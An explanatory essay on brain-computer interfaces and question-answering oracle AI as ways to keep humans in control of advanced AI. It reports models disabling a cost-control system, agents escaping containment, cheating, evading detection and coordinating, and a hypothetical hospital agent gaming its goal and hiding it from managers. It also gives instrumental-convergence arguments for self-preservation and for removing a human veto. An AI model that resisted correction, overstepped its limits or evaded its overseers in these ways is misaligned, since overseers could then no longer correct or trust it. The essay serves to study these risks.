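# Brain-computer interfaces and oracle AI as ways to keep humans in control of advanced AI

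## What the control gap is and the two proposals for closing it

Researchers and entrepreneurs have proposed brain-computer interfaces and oracle AI as ways for people to stay in control of AI systems more capable than themselves. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer, stimulates the brain, or both. An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. BCIs would make people more capable, while oracles would limit what a powerful AI does. Both address what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the control problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI more capable than people does what they intend and stays correctable.

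### Why a slightly wrong goal is hard to correct

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, describe the control problem as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party relies on another to act in its interest. An employer can take for granted much that is not written into an employee's contract, but AI developers cannot do the same with their system, because it acquires its goals in training and they do not fully control what those goals are.

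The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Sometimes this happens because the goal people give the system is only a proxy for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In other cases the goal is sound, but the system learns something else. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot.

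People can repair a faulty goal of either kind once they notice it, but this becomes harder with agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act to bring about outcomes, when they are capable enough to account for the repair in their plans. Saying that an agent has a goal is shorthand for saying that it picks actions according to how well it predicts they will produce some result. Suppose a hospital puts an agent in charge of its waiting list and sets the goal of having as few names on it as possible. The agent can shorten the list by removing every patient who misses one phone call. If the managers found out, they would change the goal, and the list would end up longer. A plan in which they never find out therefore scores higher on the agent's current goal than one in which they do. The agent can choose such a plan without malice or fear of death. A strong system may have several ways to carry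 it out, while a weak one has none.

Keeping one's present goal is an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for almost any other goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is one example. If an agent will reach its goal with probability $p$ when it keeps running and $q$ when someone switches it off, then staying on raises its chance of success by $p - q$. For most goals that extend into the future, $p$ is larger than $q$, whether the goal is to cure a disease or to count grains of sand. Bostrom thought that for software, keeping the goal matters even more than survival, because a program that can copy itself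 loses little when one copy stops. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that alters its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a deal. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a system will not lose a bad goal just by becoming more intelligent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part of this argument that concerns resources into a small mathematical model. They divide the world into $n$ regions, where region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and give the agent a utility function that adds up over the regions:

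$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent holds a pool of resources, which determines what it can do in each region, and it chooses the feasible sequence of actions that ends in the state with the highest $U$. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, so that $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. Extra resources only add to the agent's options, so they never worsen the best result it can reach. If extraction from that region yields at least as many resources as it uses, then a strategy that includes it does at least as well as one that leaves the region alone, and does better whenever the extra resources make something valuable possible elsewhere. An agent's indifference to people therefore does not protect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not hard. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the system maximises a single utility function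 over the state of the whole world, which is a strong assumption to make about a language model.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked how much of the thesis holds for an agent with random desires. He found that rationality alone still biases such an agent towards certain kinds of choice, including, in line with Bostrom's conjecture, keeping its desires as they are. This bias matters most for the control problem because correcting a system means changing what it pursues.

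Present-day models occasionally act in this way. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions of the task. In one task, the model had to save a training run before a cost-control system ended it, and the shortcut was to disable the control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling a model that success was critical had no comparable effect. This roughly fits the thesis, since the behaviour appears where the task requires it, but the test cannot establish why the models acted as they did.

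In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) report a result that fits the thesis less well. They followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through successive stages of training and scored its answers to the same 76 prompts for reasoning about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. If training a model to pursue rewards produces instrumental goals, the score should rise. It rose from 25% before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to 46% early on, but then fell to 12% by the end. The exact figures are uncertain, because the two AI judges agreed on only about 69% of the labels. The rewards also came from problems with checkable answers, which is narrower work than running a hospital list. The finding still counts against a simple rule that more reward training means more instrumental reasoning, though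 it has little bearing on far more capable systems.

### Two gaps

The control gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can check, direct or stop. People often confuse it with the ability gap, which is the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do.

The ability gap has fairly clear causes. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists advantages of digital systems over brains that grow with computing power. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its owners can copy it along with everything in its memory and let the copies share what they learn. The report estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). The gap would be widest with superintelligence, an AI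 that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A shopkeeper who cannot read accounts and hires a bookkeeper could close the ability gap between them without closing the control gap. She could take evening classes until she is as good an accountant as he is. But if he still enters two thousand transactions a week and only he can log in to the bank account, she can check very little of his work in her one free evening and cannot stop a payment. If she had instead skipped the classes and told the bank to release no large payment without her signature, she would have had some control over him even though he knew far more than she did, unless he could talk her into signing anything. Accounting skill would have helped her use that control well, but would not have given it to her.

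Some limits on checking an AI remain however capable the checker is. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues use this to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. For any harmless program, someone could write a second program that runs the first and does something harmful once it stops. The second program causes harm exactly when the first one stops, so a general test for harm would also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. They conclude that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. That seems too strong as practical advice, because the theorem rules out only a test that is right about every possible program, and a particular program could still be proved safe. The theorem applies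 equally to phone apps, which people run every day without any such guarantee. It does show that a person with a much faster brain would face the same limit.

In December 2026 the ability gap is easy to see in software, where AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genewein and colleagues mention agents converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Oversight, meaning people's ability to check an AI system's work and correct or halt it, has not kept pace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, interviewed 25 experts for a report it published in May. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of that report, says existing methods largely work for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. By December AISI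 also had its own test results. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

### Where the two proposals fit

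In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible answers to the control problem into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do. People might box it in by restricting its sensors and outputs, give it poor hardware or data, make it depend on a reward they control, or set tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Its makers might program ethical principles into it, teach it to stay within modest bounds, or give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than their own. This class also includes augmentation, which starts with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human mind, and makes it more intelligent.

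BCIs are a form of augmentation. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued for roughly this approach, linking brains to computers, up to a merge in which a human mind and an AI join so closely that they work as one. The approach is attractive because nobody has to write human values down for a machine, but those values might not survive the process. Bostrom warned in 2012 that enhancement could easily corrupt the original motives of digital minds made from a human template.

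Oracles draw on both classes, since their builders restrict the output to answers and try to give the system no goals beyond answering. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) defines them as "confined AIs that can only answer questions". Bostrom compared oracles with three other kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world indefinitely and on its own initiative to pursue broad aims. A tool, such as a route planner, performs a function without choosing actions to reach a goal of its own. The agents that companies now sell, which can work on an instruction for hours, are closest to genies. The best-developed oracle proposal at present is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio and the institute LawZero, which aims for a system with no goals at all.

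The two proposals therefore address different gaps. BCIs would narrow the ability gap, which helps with control only to the extent that people lose control because they lack ability. An oracle leaves the ability gap open and may have far more knowledge than anyone who consults it. Its advocates hope to narrow the control gap by reducing how much people have to control.

### What a brain-computer interface does

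Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode detects as changes in voltage. A computer program called a decoder turns these recordings into commands. To train a decoder to move a cursor, researchers record activity while the user imagines moving a hand in various directions, and the program learns which patterns of activity go with which direction. A simple decoder counts the pulses at each electrode over a fraction of a second and uses a weighted sum of the counts as the cursor's velocity. After training, the user can move the cursor by imagining a movement. The decoder has learned only a correlation between activity in one patch of the brain and one family of intentions, which is much less than access to a person's thoughts.

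All of this is reading, which means recording signals from the brain. Writing means putting signals into it, usually by sending a small current through an electrode to make nearby neurons fire. Doctors use such stimulation to reduce tremor in Parkinson's disease, and researchers have made blind volunteers see spots of light by stimulating the visual part of the brain. But a spot of light carries far less information than a paragraph of text, and the current isn't selective about which nearby neurons it excites. Implanted devices require surgery but can record single neurons. Non-invasive devices, such as a cap of electrodes on the scalp, don't require surgery but record less detail, because the skull blurs the signal and each sensor picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

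Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among $N$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. A channel's information rate is the number of bits that pass through it per second. Someone who uses a BCI to pick keys on a 32-key screen conveys 5 bits with each key, since $2^5 = 32$. At two keys a second, the rate is 10 bits per second if every selection is correct and all keys are equally likely. Mistakes lower the rate, and so does predictability, since a letter that is easy to guess, such as the "u" after a "q" in English, carries almost no information.

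Some people want humans to raise their own abilities through BCIs, others want developers to build oracles instead of agents, and critics think neither would change the control problem. They disagree about how much information can pass between a brain and a computer, whether a faster human can control a faster machine, whether developers can train a predictor without it acquiring goals, whether an oracle's answers can inform people without steering them, and whether people would settle for an oracle when agents are available.

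## The case for linking human brains to computers

The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three ways BCIs might help people deal with advanced AI. Enhancement would make people more capable. A merge would join a person's mind with an AI. Alignment aid would use recordings of brain activity to train AI systems that better reflect what people want. Enhancement and merging need devices that write to the brain as well as read from it, and probably far better implants than exist now. Alignment aid only requires reading brain activity, so some versions of it might work with the scalp caps that researchers already use.

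### Enhancing the people who oversee AI

Someone who reviews an AI's code often has to stop to look something up, such as what an unfamiliar function does. A BCI could shorten the interruption. In Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why essay on Elon Musk's BCI company, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Urban and the writer Ramez Naam describe four levels of lookup. At the first, the answer appears as text in the mind's eye. At the second, the person knows the answer a moment after wanting it, as if recalling it. At the third, they can't tell whether a fact came from their own memory or from the internet. At the fourth, they understand a whole book or subject as if they had studied it. Naam thought that all four were possible but that the fourth would take a very long time, if it ever came.

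Most of the value for oversight is at the fourth level. Reviewers can already look up a fact in seconds, and they more often miss things because they don't understand how the parts of a program work together. If the facts come from the AI under review, getting them faster also helps only if that AI is honest.

Better working memory might help more. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a survey of the arguments on both sides, niplav imagines a device that lets people hold about eleven items in mind at once instead of about seven. That would raise the number of pairs they could consider from 21 to 55, which matters because the flaw in a plan often lies in how two of its steps interact.

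BCIs might also let people exchange ideas without putting them into words. Musk told Urban that this would be "consensual telepathy", and that nobody could read a thought its owner did not choose to send. Urban's examples include an inexperienced surgeon whose mentors watch an operation through her eyes, think advice to her and, if something goes badly wrong, take control of her hands. A team overseeing an AI could work the same way, with a specialist joining a colleague as soon as something looks odd. At present the colleague would have to explain the suspicion in writing, which is hard when it is vague.

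A less ambitious device would monitor the attention of the person overseeing the AI. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) discusses headbands that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to detect when the wearer's attention drifts. Chinese schools have tried one on pupils. A person who approves hundreds of an agent's requests a day will at some point stop reading them, and a headband could signal when a colleague should take over. Erler and Müller note that critics question how reliably such headbands measure attention, and that a device may not be able to tell whether the wearer is concentrating on work or on a phone.

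In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns considers whether BCIs could, within five years, give people real-time oversight of advanced AI and let them intervene faster. The talk was for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. How much time a BCI would save depends on where the delay is. "Stop" is a one-bit message that anyone can send by pressing a key, so a BCI that only replaced the key would save a fraction of a second. It would save more if it could detect alarm before the overseer was aware of it. Urban describes a similar effect in driving, where the brain starts reacting to an obstacle before the driver knows it is there. But a system that halted at the slightest sign of alarm would often halt for no reason, and people tend to switch such systems off.

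The most ambitious version of enhancement would use BCIs to make some researchers far more intelligent than anyone is today. niplav suggests that these researchers might avert a looming catastrophe by some decisive act, or make artificial superintelligence unnecessary. They would need to get the devices before, or instead of, the people who are making AI more capable, since the same implant would speed up that work too.

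### Musk's argument for a merge

Musk wants to go further and remove the separation between the person and the AI. He outlined the idea in a 2016 interview with Sam Altman, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, and gave Urban a fuller version the next year. He assumes that AI will vastly surpass people and that nobody will stop this. He told Urban that he had tried for years to raise the alarm, without effect, and had decided to help develop AI in a good way instead.

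His next premise is that people are already partly digital. In Musk's simplified picture, the brain has an older layer, the limbic system, which supplies drives and emotions, and a newer one, the cortex, which does the thinking. Email, phones and applications form a third layer outside the skull. He told Altman that this layer makes people "effectively superhuman", but that the link to it is very slow, especially for output, when people type with two thumbs. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the same complaint in September 2026 when he joined Subsense, a startup that hopes to read and stimulate the brain with inhaled nanoparticles. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he described external devices such as smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI.

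Musk argued that an AI will act independently if people communicate with it too slowly, and that the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn against them. A fast enough link, he argued, would make the AI part of the person. Just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", they would say "I got it" when their AI layer solved a problem. Musk wanted such a layer to be available to anyone who wished to have one. There would then be no separate AI to fear, and no dictator with the only powerful AI, "because we are the AI, collectively".

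Musk had two different fears. In the interview with Altman, he was mostly afraid that a small group might monopolise advanced AI or that a dictator might steal it. Wide access is a reasonable answer to that, although it also arms many bad actors. He added that a widespread merge would "solve the control problem as well", explaining that people would not have to worry about an "evil dictator AI". By 2017 he was also worried that AI systems might have goals contrary to human interests, and wide access does little about that. If a billion people were each linked to a copy of the same misaligned system, the misalignment would be more widespread than before. The argument that a merge would address this second fear depends entirely on the claim that a fast link turns the AI's goals into the person's own.

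Musk's best evidence for the claim is the human brain. The cortex is far better at planning than the limbic system, yet it spends much of its effort on getting the food, company and rest that the limbic system makes people want. Musk said he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. So in at least one case, a more capable system works on behalf of a simpler one, with fast connections between them.

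Fast connections are probably not why the cortex and limbic system work together, though. The two evolved together, grow in the same body and die with it. An AI in a data centre shares none of this history, however fast its connection to the brain. niplav calls the analogy leaky, and critics add that a merge is safe only if the AI is already aligned. Feeling that the AI is part of oneself is not reassuring either, because a person it was secretly steering might feel the same way. Urban himself imagined a hacker using a BCI to change someone's vote without the person finding out.

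When Urban pointed out that people would still think much more slowly than computers, Musk replied that making the link orders of magnitude faster would not solve every problem, but would improve matters and was "directionally correct". He added the condition that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of the merged interface. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be able to use such an interface in about eight to ten years. Naam guessed that it might take fifty.

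### Altman and the two species

Altman made his own argument in *The Merge*, a short blog post from 2017, two years after he helped found OpenAI. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, and that humans and superhuman AI would both want to be the dominant species. He concluded that a merge is probably the best case, since everyone would then be on one team and care about everyone else's well-being. Otherwise, he thought, people would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

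The argument makes a stronger case for the danger than for the remedy. Conflict arises when two parties have incompatible aims, and it ends when their aims or their abilities change. Physically joining the parties need not change either, just as sharing a country does not prevent civil war. Altman's idea of a merge was also very broad. It might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might "just become really close friends with a chatbot". Such a friendship could end, and it would not guarantee that the person and the chatbot shared the same aims.

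Altman also thought that the merge had already begun. In his examples, phones direct what people do and when, feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. These examples are a problem for anyone who hopes that the merge will keep people in control, because in each one the link between person and machine has become closer while the influence has mostly run from the machine to the person.

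Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* reaches the same conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. It argues that strict limits on AI would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will accept the risk of going without them. In that case, it is hard to see how people will keep control of the world without other breakthroughs, such as a faster merging of humans and machines. This argument gives a reason to want such a merger to work, but doesn't establish whether it would.

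### What Musk and Altman say now

Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and moves a computer cursor by thinking about where it should go. The implant reads movement signals from one part of his brain and connects him to the AI systems he uses no more closely than a mouse would. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE*, presents Arbaugh as the start of a new era in which human and artificial intelligence become one, but his control of a cursor is weak evidence for that.

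Musk still talks about using brain implants for more than medicine. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reported in June that he expected the technology to restore speech, sight and walking and one day to provide "superhuman cybernetic abilities". But he has become less hopeful about humans staying in control. According to SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a forum user's summary of his July interview with *The Economist*, he doubted people would still be in charge in ten years and compared the coming difference in intelligence to the one between humans and chimpanzees. As a precaution, he proposed that competing AI companies examine each other's models for a week or two before release, a measure that doesn't involve brain interfaces. In October, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological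 Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported him saying that being the bootloader could count as success if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth. In 2017 Altman had offered the merge as the way to avoid being only a bootloader.

Altman has since co-founded a BCI company called Merge Labs. The company grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that built a device for imaging the brain with ultrasound, and it wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Investors including OpenAI put $252 million into its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI wrote that technology becomes more useful whenever people get a more direct way to express what they intend, and that BCIs will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. These reasons are about making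 computers easier to use, and none of them concerns keeping AI under control. OpenAI also expects AI to infer the user's intent from "limited and noisy signals", so the computer would act on an AI's interpretation of what the user wants.

*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) gives the fullest recent picture of what linking brains to computers would be like. Naomi Bashkansky, who cites both Musk and Altman, left OpenAI in July to join Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. In a scene she imagines for 2027, she looks over an agent's charts and feels vaguely confused by the labels. Conduit's model converts the feeling into an instruction to relabel them and sends it automatically. She forecasts that by 2035 devices will also write to the brain and the AI will feel like another limb. She calls this a human-in-the-loop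 future in which AI empowers people rather than replacing them.

Bashkansky is candid that the decoder will have to guess. She compares it to satellite navigation, where a noisy signal becomes useful once a map shows where the roads are. Here the map is what a language model knows about the things people tend to say. The calculation follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{intention} \mid \text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal} \mid \text{intention}) \times P(\text{intention})$$

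Suppose an overseer approves 95% of an agent's requests, and her brain signal for the current request is four times as likely if she wants to refuse it as if she wants to approve it. The odds of approval against refusal are then $0.95 \times 1$ to $0.05 \times 4$, or 0.95 to 0.20, so the decoder reports approval, with a probability of 83%. Guessing this way is right most often over many requests, but it gives poor control because it tends to miss the rare refusals that are the reason for having an overseer. A decoder could require confirmation whenever the stakes are high, but it would then lose the speed that made it attractive.

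### What "merge" could mean

niplav looked for a clear account of how a merge would keep AI safe, found none, and worked out what the word could mean. A person might supply an AI system's values, some of its thinking, or a veto over its actions. The hospital agent that shortens a waiting list by removing patients who miss one phone call shows how these differ.

If the manager supplies the values, the agent shows her possible outcomes, her BCI conveys how much she likes each one, and the agent looks for ways to bring about those she likes best. She would presumably dislike a list made short by wrongly removing patients, if the agent showed her the removals. Another version would read her values directly from her brain, without showing her outcomes. niplav doubts that this is possible, because the brain probably doesn't clearly separate what a person ultimately wants from the plans and habits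 that serve it.

The manager could instead do part of the thinking. Engineers would identify the part of the system most likely to go wrong, perhaps long-term planning, and give it to a person with a BCI. The manager would decide how to shorten the waiting list over the coming year, and the AI would write the letters and book the appointments. This keeps the dangerous choices with a human, but the whole system has to wait for her, so a rival hospital whose agent does its own planning would move faster.

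With a veto, the agent does everything and the manager can block any action. niplav points out that a misaligned agent then has a strong reason to get rid of the veto, as it would with any off switch. And the manager has to understand what she is allowing. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models this limit. Let $\Phi_H$ be the processing capacity of the brain and $I_{\text{flow}}$ the information that has to pass between the brain and the machine before a person can consent to something. The amount of processing that goes into genuine consent is

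$$I = g(\Phi_H, I_{\text{flow}}) \le g(\Phi_H, \Phi_H)$$

where $g$ rises with both quantities. The inequality holds because the brain has to handle everything that flows through it, so $I_{\text{flow}}$ cannot exceed $\Phi_H$. The capacity of the machine does not appear at all, and making it a thousand times more powerful does not let a person truly consent to anything more complicated. Kitamura builds much of this result into an assumption, namely that whatever makes consent valid must happen in the user's own brain. Someone who believes that the AI layer is part of the person would reject the assumption. But they would then have to accept that the AI can give consent on the person's behalf, and few people who want a veto have that in mind.

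The proponents have not chosen among these arrangements. Musk's remark that AI should be linked to the will of a large number of people comes closest to supplying values, but he did not describe a mechanism, and Erler and Müller also found the details of his plan unclear. Urban's essay explains that a person and their AI layer might disagree and that the debate would feel like thinking, but it does not explain who would win. Bashkansky is much more specific about the interface, in which the person supplies a stream of wishes and the agents carry them out, but people already use agents this way. The proponents leave open who has the last word, which is what the control problem is about.

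### Training AI on brain signals

Using BCIs to aid alignment is a more modest proposal, and its proponents have described more of the steps involved. When companies train a model on human feedback, a person typically compares two answers and picks the better one, which conveys at most one bit of information. That person may have found the chosen answer confusing, funny or slightly repellent. A BCI could record these reactions and add them to the training signal. It might also help with models that learn to convince evaluators without being correct, if it revealed unease that an evaluator had dismissed.

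Brain recordings might also help an AI learn human values, because the same behaviour can have many explanations. A man who gives to charity may care about the cause, his reputation or his tax bill, and data on his brain activity as he decided could rule some of these out. Recordings could also supplement the text that language models learn from, which is only the end product of thinking. A model trained to reproduce the writer's brain activity as well as the text might learn to reach its sentences in a more human way. That matters if the danger comes from systems that talk like people but rely on inhuman concepts.

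The simplest way to train an AI on brain signals is to use them as its reward. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce an error signal that EEG can detect. A person could watch a machine work while a decoder labeled each of its movements right or wrong from the person's brain activity. A learning program could use these labels as its reward, so the person would not have to press a button or say anything.

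Such a decoder would make many mistakes, but learning can survive them. Let the true verdict $r$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that the decoder flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. The average of the decoded verdict is then

$$E[\hat{r}] = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\, r$$

A decoder that is right 75% of the time gives a signal half as strong as a perfect decoder's, but the signal still points in the right direction on average. If the person sees the same movement nine times, a majority vote of the decoder's readings is right about 95% of the time. This only works when the mistakes are random. If the decoder regularly mistakes surprise for disapproval, the majority vote will be wrong too, and the system will learn to avoid surprising people even when the surprise is welcome.

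Conduit is betting that the main obstacle to better decoders is a lack of data. Bashkansky reports that the similarity between the predictions of Conduit's model and what people wrote rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of recordings, so going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 improves it as much as going from 100 to 1,000. That is encouraging for a company that can record cheaply from many people, but less so for anyone who needs an implant to get the signal, because few people will agree to surgery to label data. The measure also concerns what people wrote, which is much easier to check than what they value.

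The main objection to alignment aid is that someone has to establish what a brain signal means, for example that a given pattern indicates approval and not relief, or boredom with the question. The usual reply is that researchers can calibrate the decoder by showing people things that reliably disgust or amuse them, asking what they feel, and training it on the answers. Imitation may not need this step, because a model can reproduce the raw activity without anyone having to interpret it.

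Calibration works best for reactions that people can already report, however, and simpler methods are available for those. Asking evaluators to rate answers from 1 to 10 raises the maximum information per answer from one bit to about 3.3 bits without any hardware, and cameras can record facial expressions and pupil size. A BCI has most to offer where people cannot describe their own reactions, but in those cases nobody can check the decoder. Using the decoder's output as a reward is also risky. Training a model to produce the brain state of approval reinforces whatever produces that state, and flattery may do so more reliably than good work.

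In January 2023, after interest at a Foresight Institute event in Paris, 16 researchers spent two hours comparing these ideas. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* groups their suggestions into six clusters: extracting human knowledge, enhancing people, studying how people form values, interleaving human and AI thinking, emulating whole brains in software, and using brain signals as rewards. Small groups then ranked the clusters. Participants generally rated the clusters they expected to help most with alignment as the least feasible and slowest to develop. The exception was interleaving human and AI thinking, the closest of the six to a merge, which they thought would be slow and hard to build and would not help much even if it worked. A two-hour exercise is weak evidence, and nobody joined the group that was supposed to rank the costs. Still, even these participants,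 who had come looking for ways neurotechnology could help, worried that the hardware would not be ready before the AI it was meant for.

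## The case for AI that answers questions and does not act

An oracle would leave people's brains as they are and restrict the AI instead. The case for building one rests on the claim that most of a superintelligence's value comes from its knowledge, while its actions create most of the danger. If developers can build a system that has the knowledge but does not act, people would get most of the benefit with much less risk.

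If a superintelligence found a cure for a cancer, the valuable part would be the description of a molecule and the reasons to think it works. Chemists could make the molecule and doctors could run a trial. An agent with the goal of curing the cancer could also order the chemicals, hire a laboratory and recruit the patients. It would be faster, but each step would give it a way to do harm if its goal is slightly wrong. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. A system that only answers questions could still deceive its reader, but it would have no direct means of doing the rest.

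The hospital agent that shortens the waiting list by removing patients who miss one phone call would also be much less dangerous as an oracle. It would only show the manager its plan, and she could reject it and ask for another. This protection depends on her recognising a bad plan, so it works best for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, and worst for plans whose flaws take years to appear.

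An oracle's makers also have less to specify than the makers of an AI that acts. Stuart Armstrong, who has researched oracles since the early 2010s, illustrated this on the forum LessWrong with an imagined television debate between Hitler and Gandhi. They want opposite things from a superintelligence that can act, but when the moderator asks what they would want from an oracle, both say it should stay in its box and answer accurately. People who disagree about nearly everything can still agree on what a correct answer is, at least for many questions.

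### The 2012 design

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Their oracle runs on a computer in one place, with a switch that turns it off without destroying the hardware or the data. Its background knowledge is kept in a separate read-only store, so its operators can add or withhold information. When the oracle receives a question, it may consult a database or ask for clarification before answering. After a few follow-up questions, the operators reset it, which erases everything it worked out during the exchange.

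The reset is meant to remove an incentive to answer badly. If an oracle's goal were to answer as many questions as well as possible, it might answer poorly now so that its operators would buy it a bigger computer, which would improve its later answers. An oracle whose goal is only to answer the current question well would gain nothing by doing this.

The three authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. They reviewed many ways of confining one, from physical isolation to limits on what it can say and changes to its motivation, and found problems with all of them. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* notes that the paper also discusses how an oracle could exploit its operators' psychological weaknesses. The authors took this risk seriously because the oracle they had in mind is still an agent that picks its words to achieve one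 goal, answering well.

### What counts as an accurate answer

Even a perfectly well-meaning oracle would have trouble following the instruction to answer accurately. If someone asks why a bridge collapsed, the complete answer is a history of every force on every piece of steel, which nobody could read. A useful answer might be that the operator had postponed repairs to a cracked joint. That leaves out almost everything, but it is a good summary because people care about who could have prevented the collapse. A metallurgist and a judge would each want a different summary.

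The oracle therefore needs a standard for good simplification, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw two ways to provide one. The oracle could predict how a reader will understand each possible answer and choose the one that leaves the reader best informed. But it would then be choosing answers for their effect on a human mind, which the three considered very dangerous. Alternatively, programmers could define in advance what counts as an approximate but informative answer, which would require them to write down much of how people think.

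Asking for a single probability in reply to a yes-or-no question avoids much of this, because the oracle has no wording to choose. A probability in whole percentages also carries at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden message. People could still learn a lot from such answers. If exactly one of a trillion candidate molecules works, and the oracle is always certain and correct, they could find it with 40 questions of the form "Is it in the first half of this list?", since $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion.

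The paper also considers how to reward an oracle for honest probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability of "yes" that the oracle reports, and let $I$ be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The quadratic rule pays $1 - (I - q)^2$. If the oracle's real estimate is $p$, it can expect to earn

$$E = 1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of $E$ as $q$ changes is $2(p - q)$, so the expected reward is highest when the oracle reports $q = p$. The expected reward is then $1 - p(1-p)$, which is 1 for a question the oracle is certain about and 0.75 for a toss-up. Honest reporting earns the most on each question, but an oracle rewarded over many questions earns more if people ask it easy ones. The authors warned that a badly designed rule could lead it to use its social skills to get people to ask easy questions.

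Some ambiguity remains even in a yes-or-no question. With "Is this drug safe?", for example, somebody has to decide how many side effects a drug can have and still count as safe. The yes-or-no format leaves that decision to the person who writes the question, who at least knows what they meant by "safe".

### Advisors, predictors, tools and services

The LessWrong entry distinguishes several kinds of oracle, following a taxonomy that Luke Muehlhauser based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. An advisor answers questions about what people ought to do. A question-answerer works out the answer to a question from data about the world. A predictor uses data to give a probability distribution over future data. At the hospital, an advisor might recommend opening on Saturdays, a question-answerer might work out how many more patients that would treat, and a predictor would give probabilities for different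 lengths of next month's list.

Advisors are the hardest to make safe, because a good recommendation depends on everything people value. According to the entry, building one is as hard as building an AI with the right values. Other systems can also easily end up giving advice, since an answer to "What would treat the most patients?" will often serve as a recommendation. Predictors are the easiest to make safe, although their predictions could still influence people.

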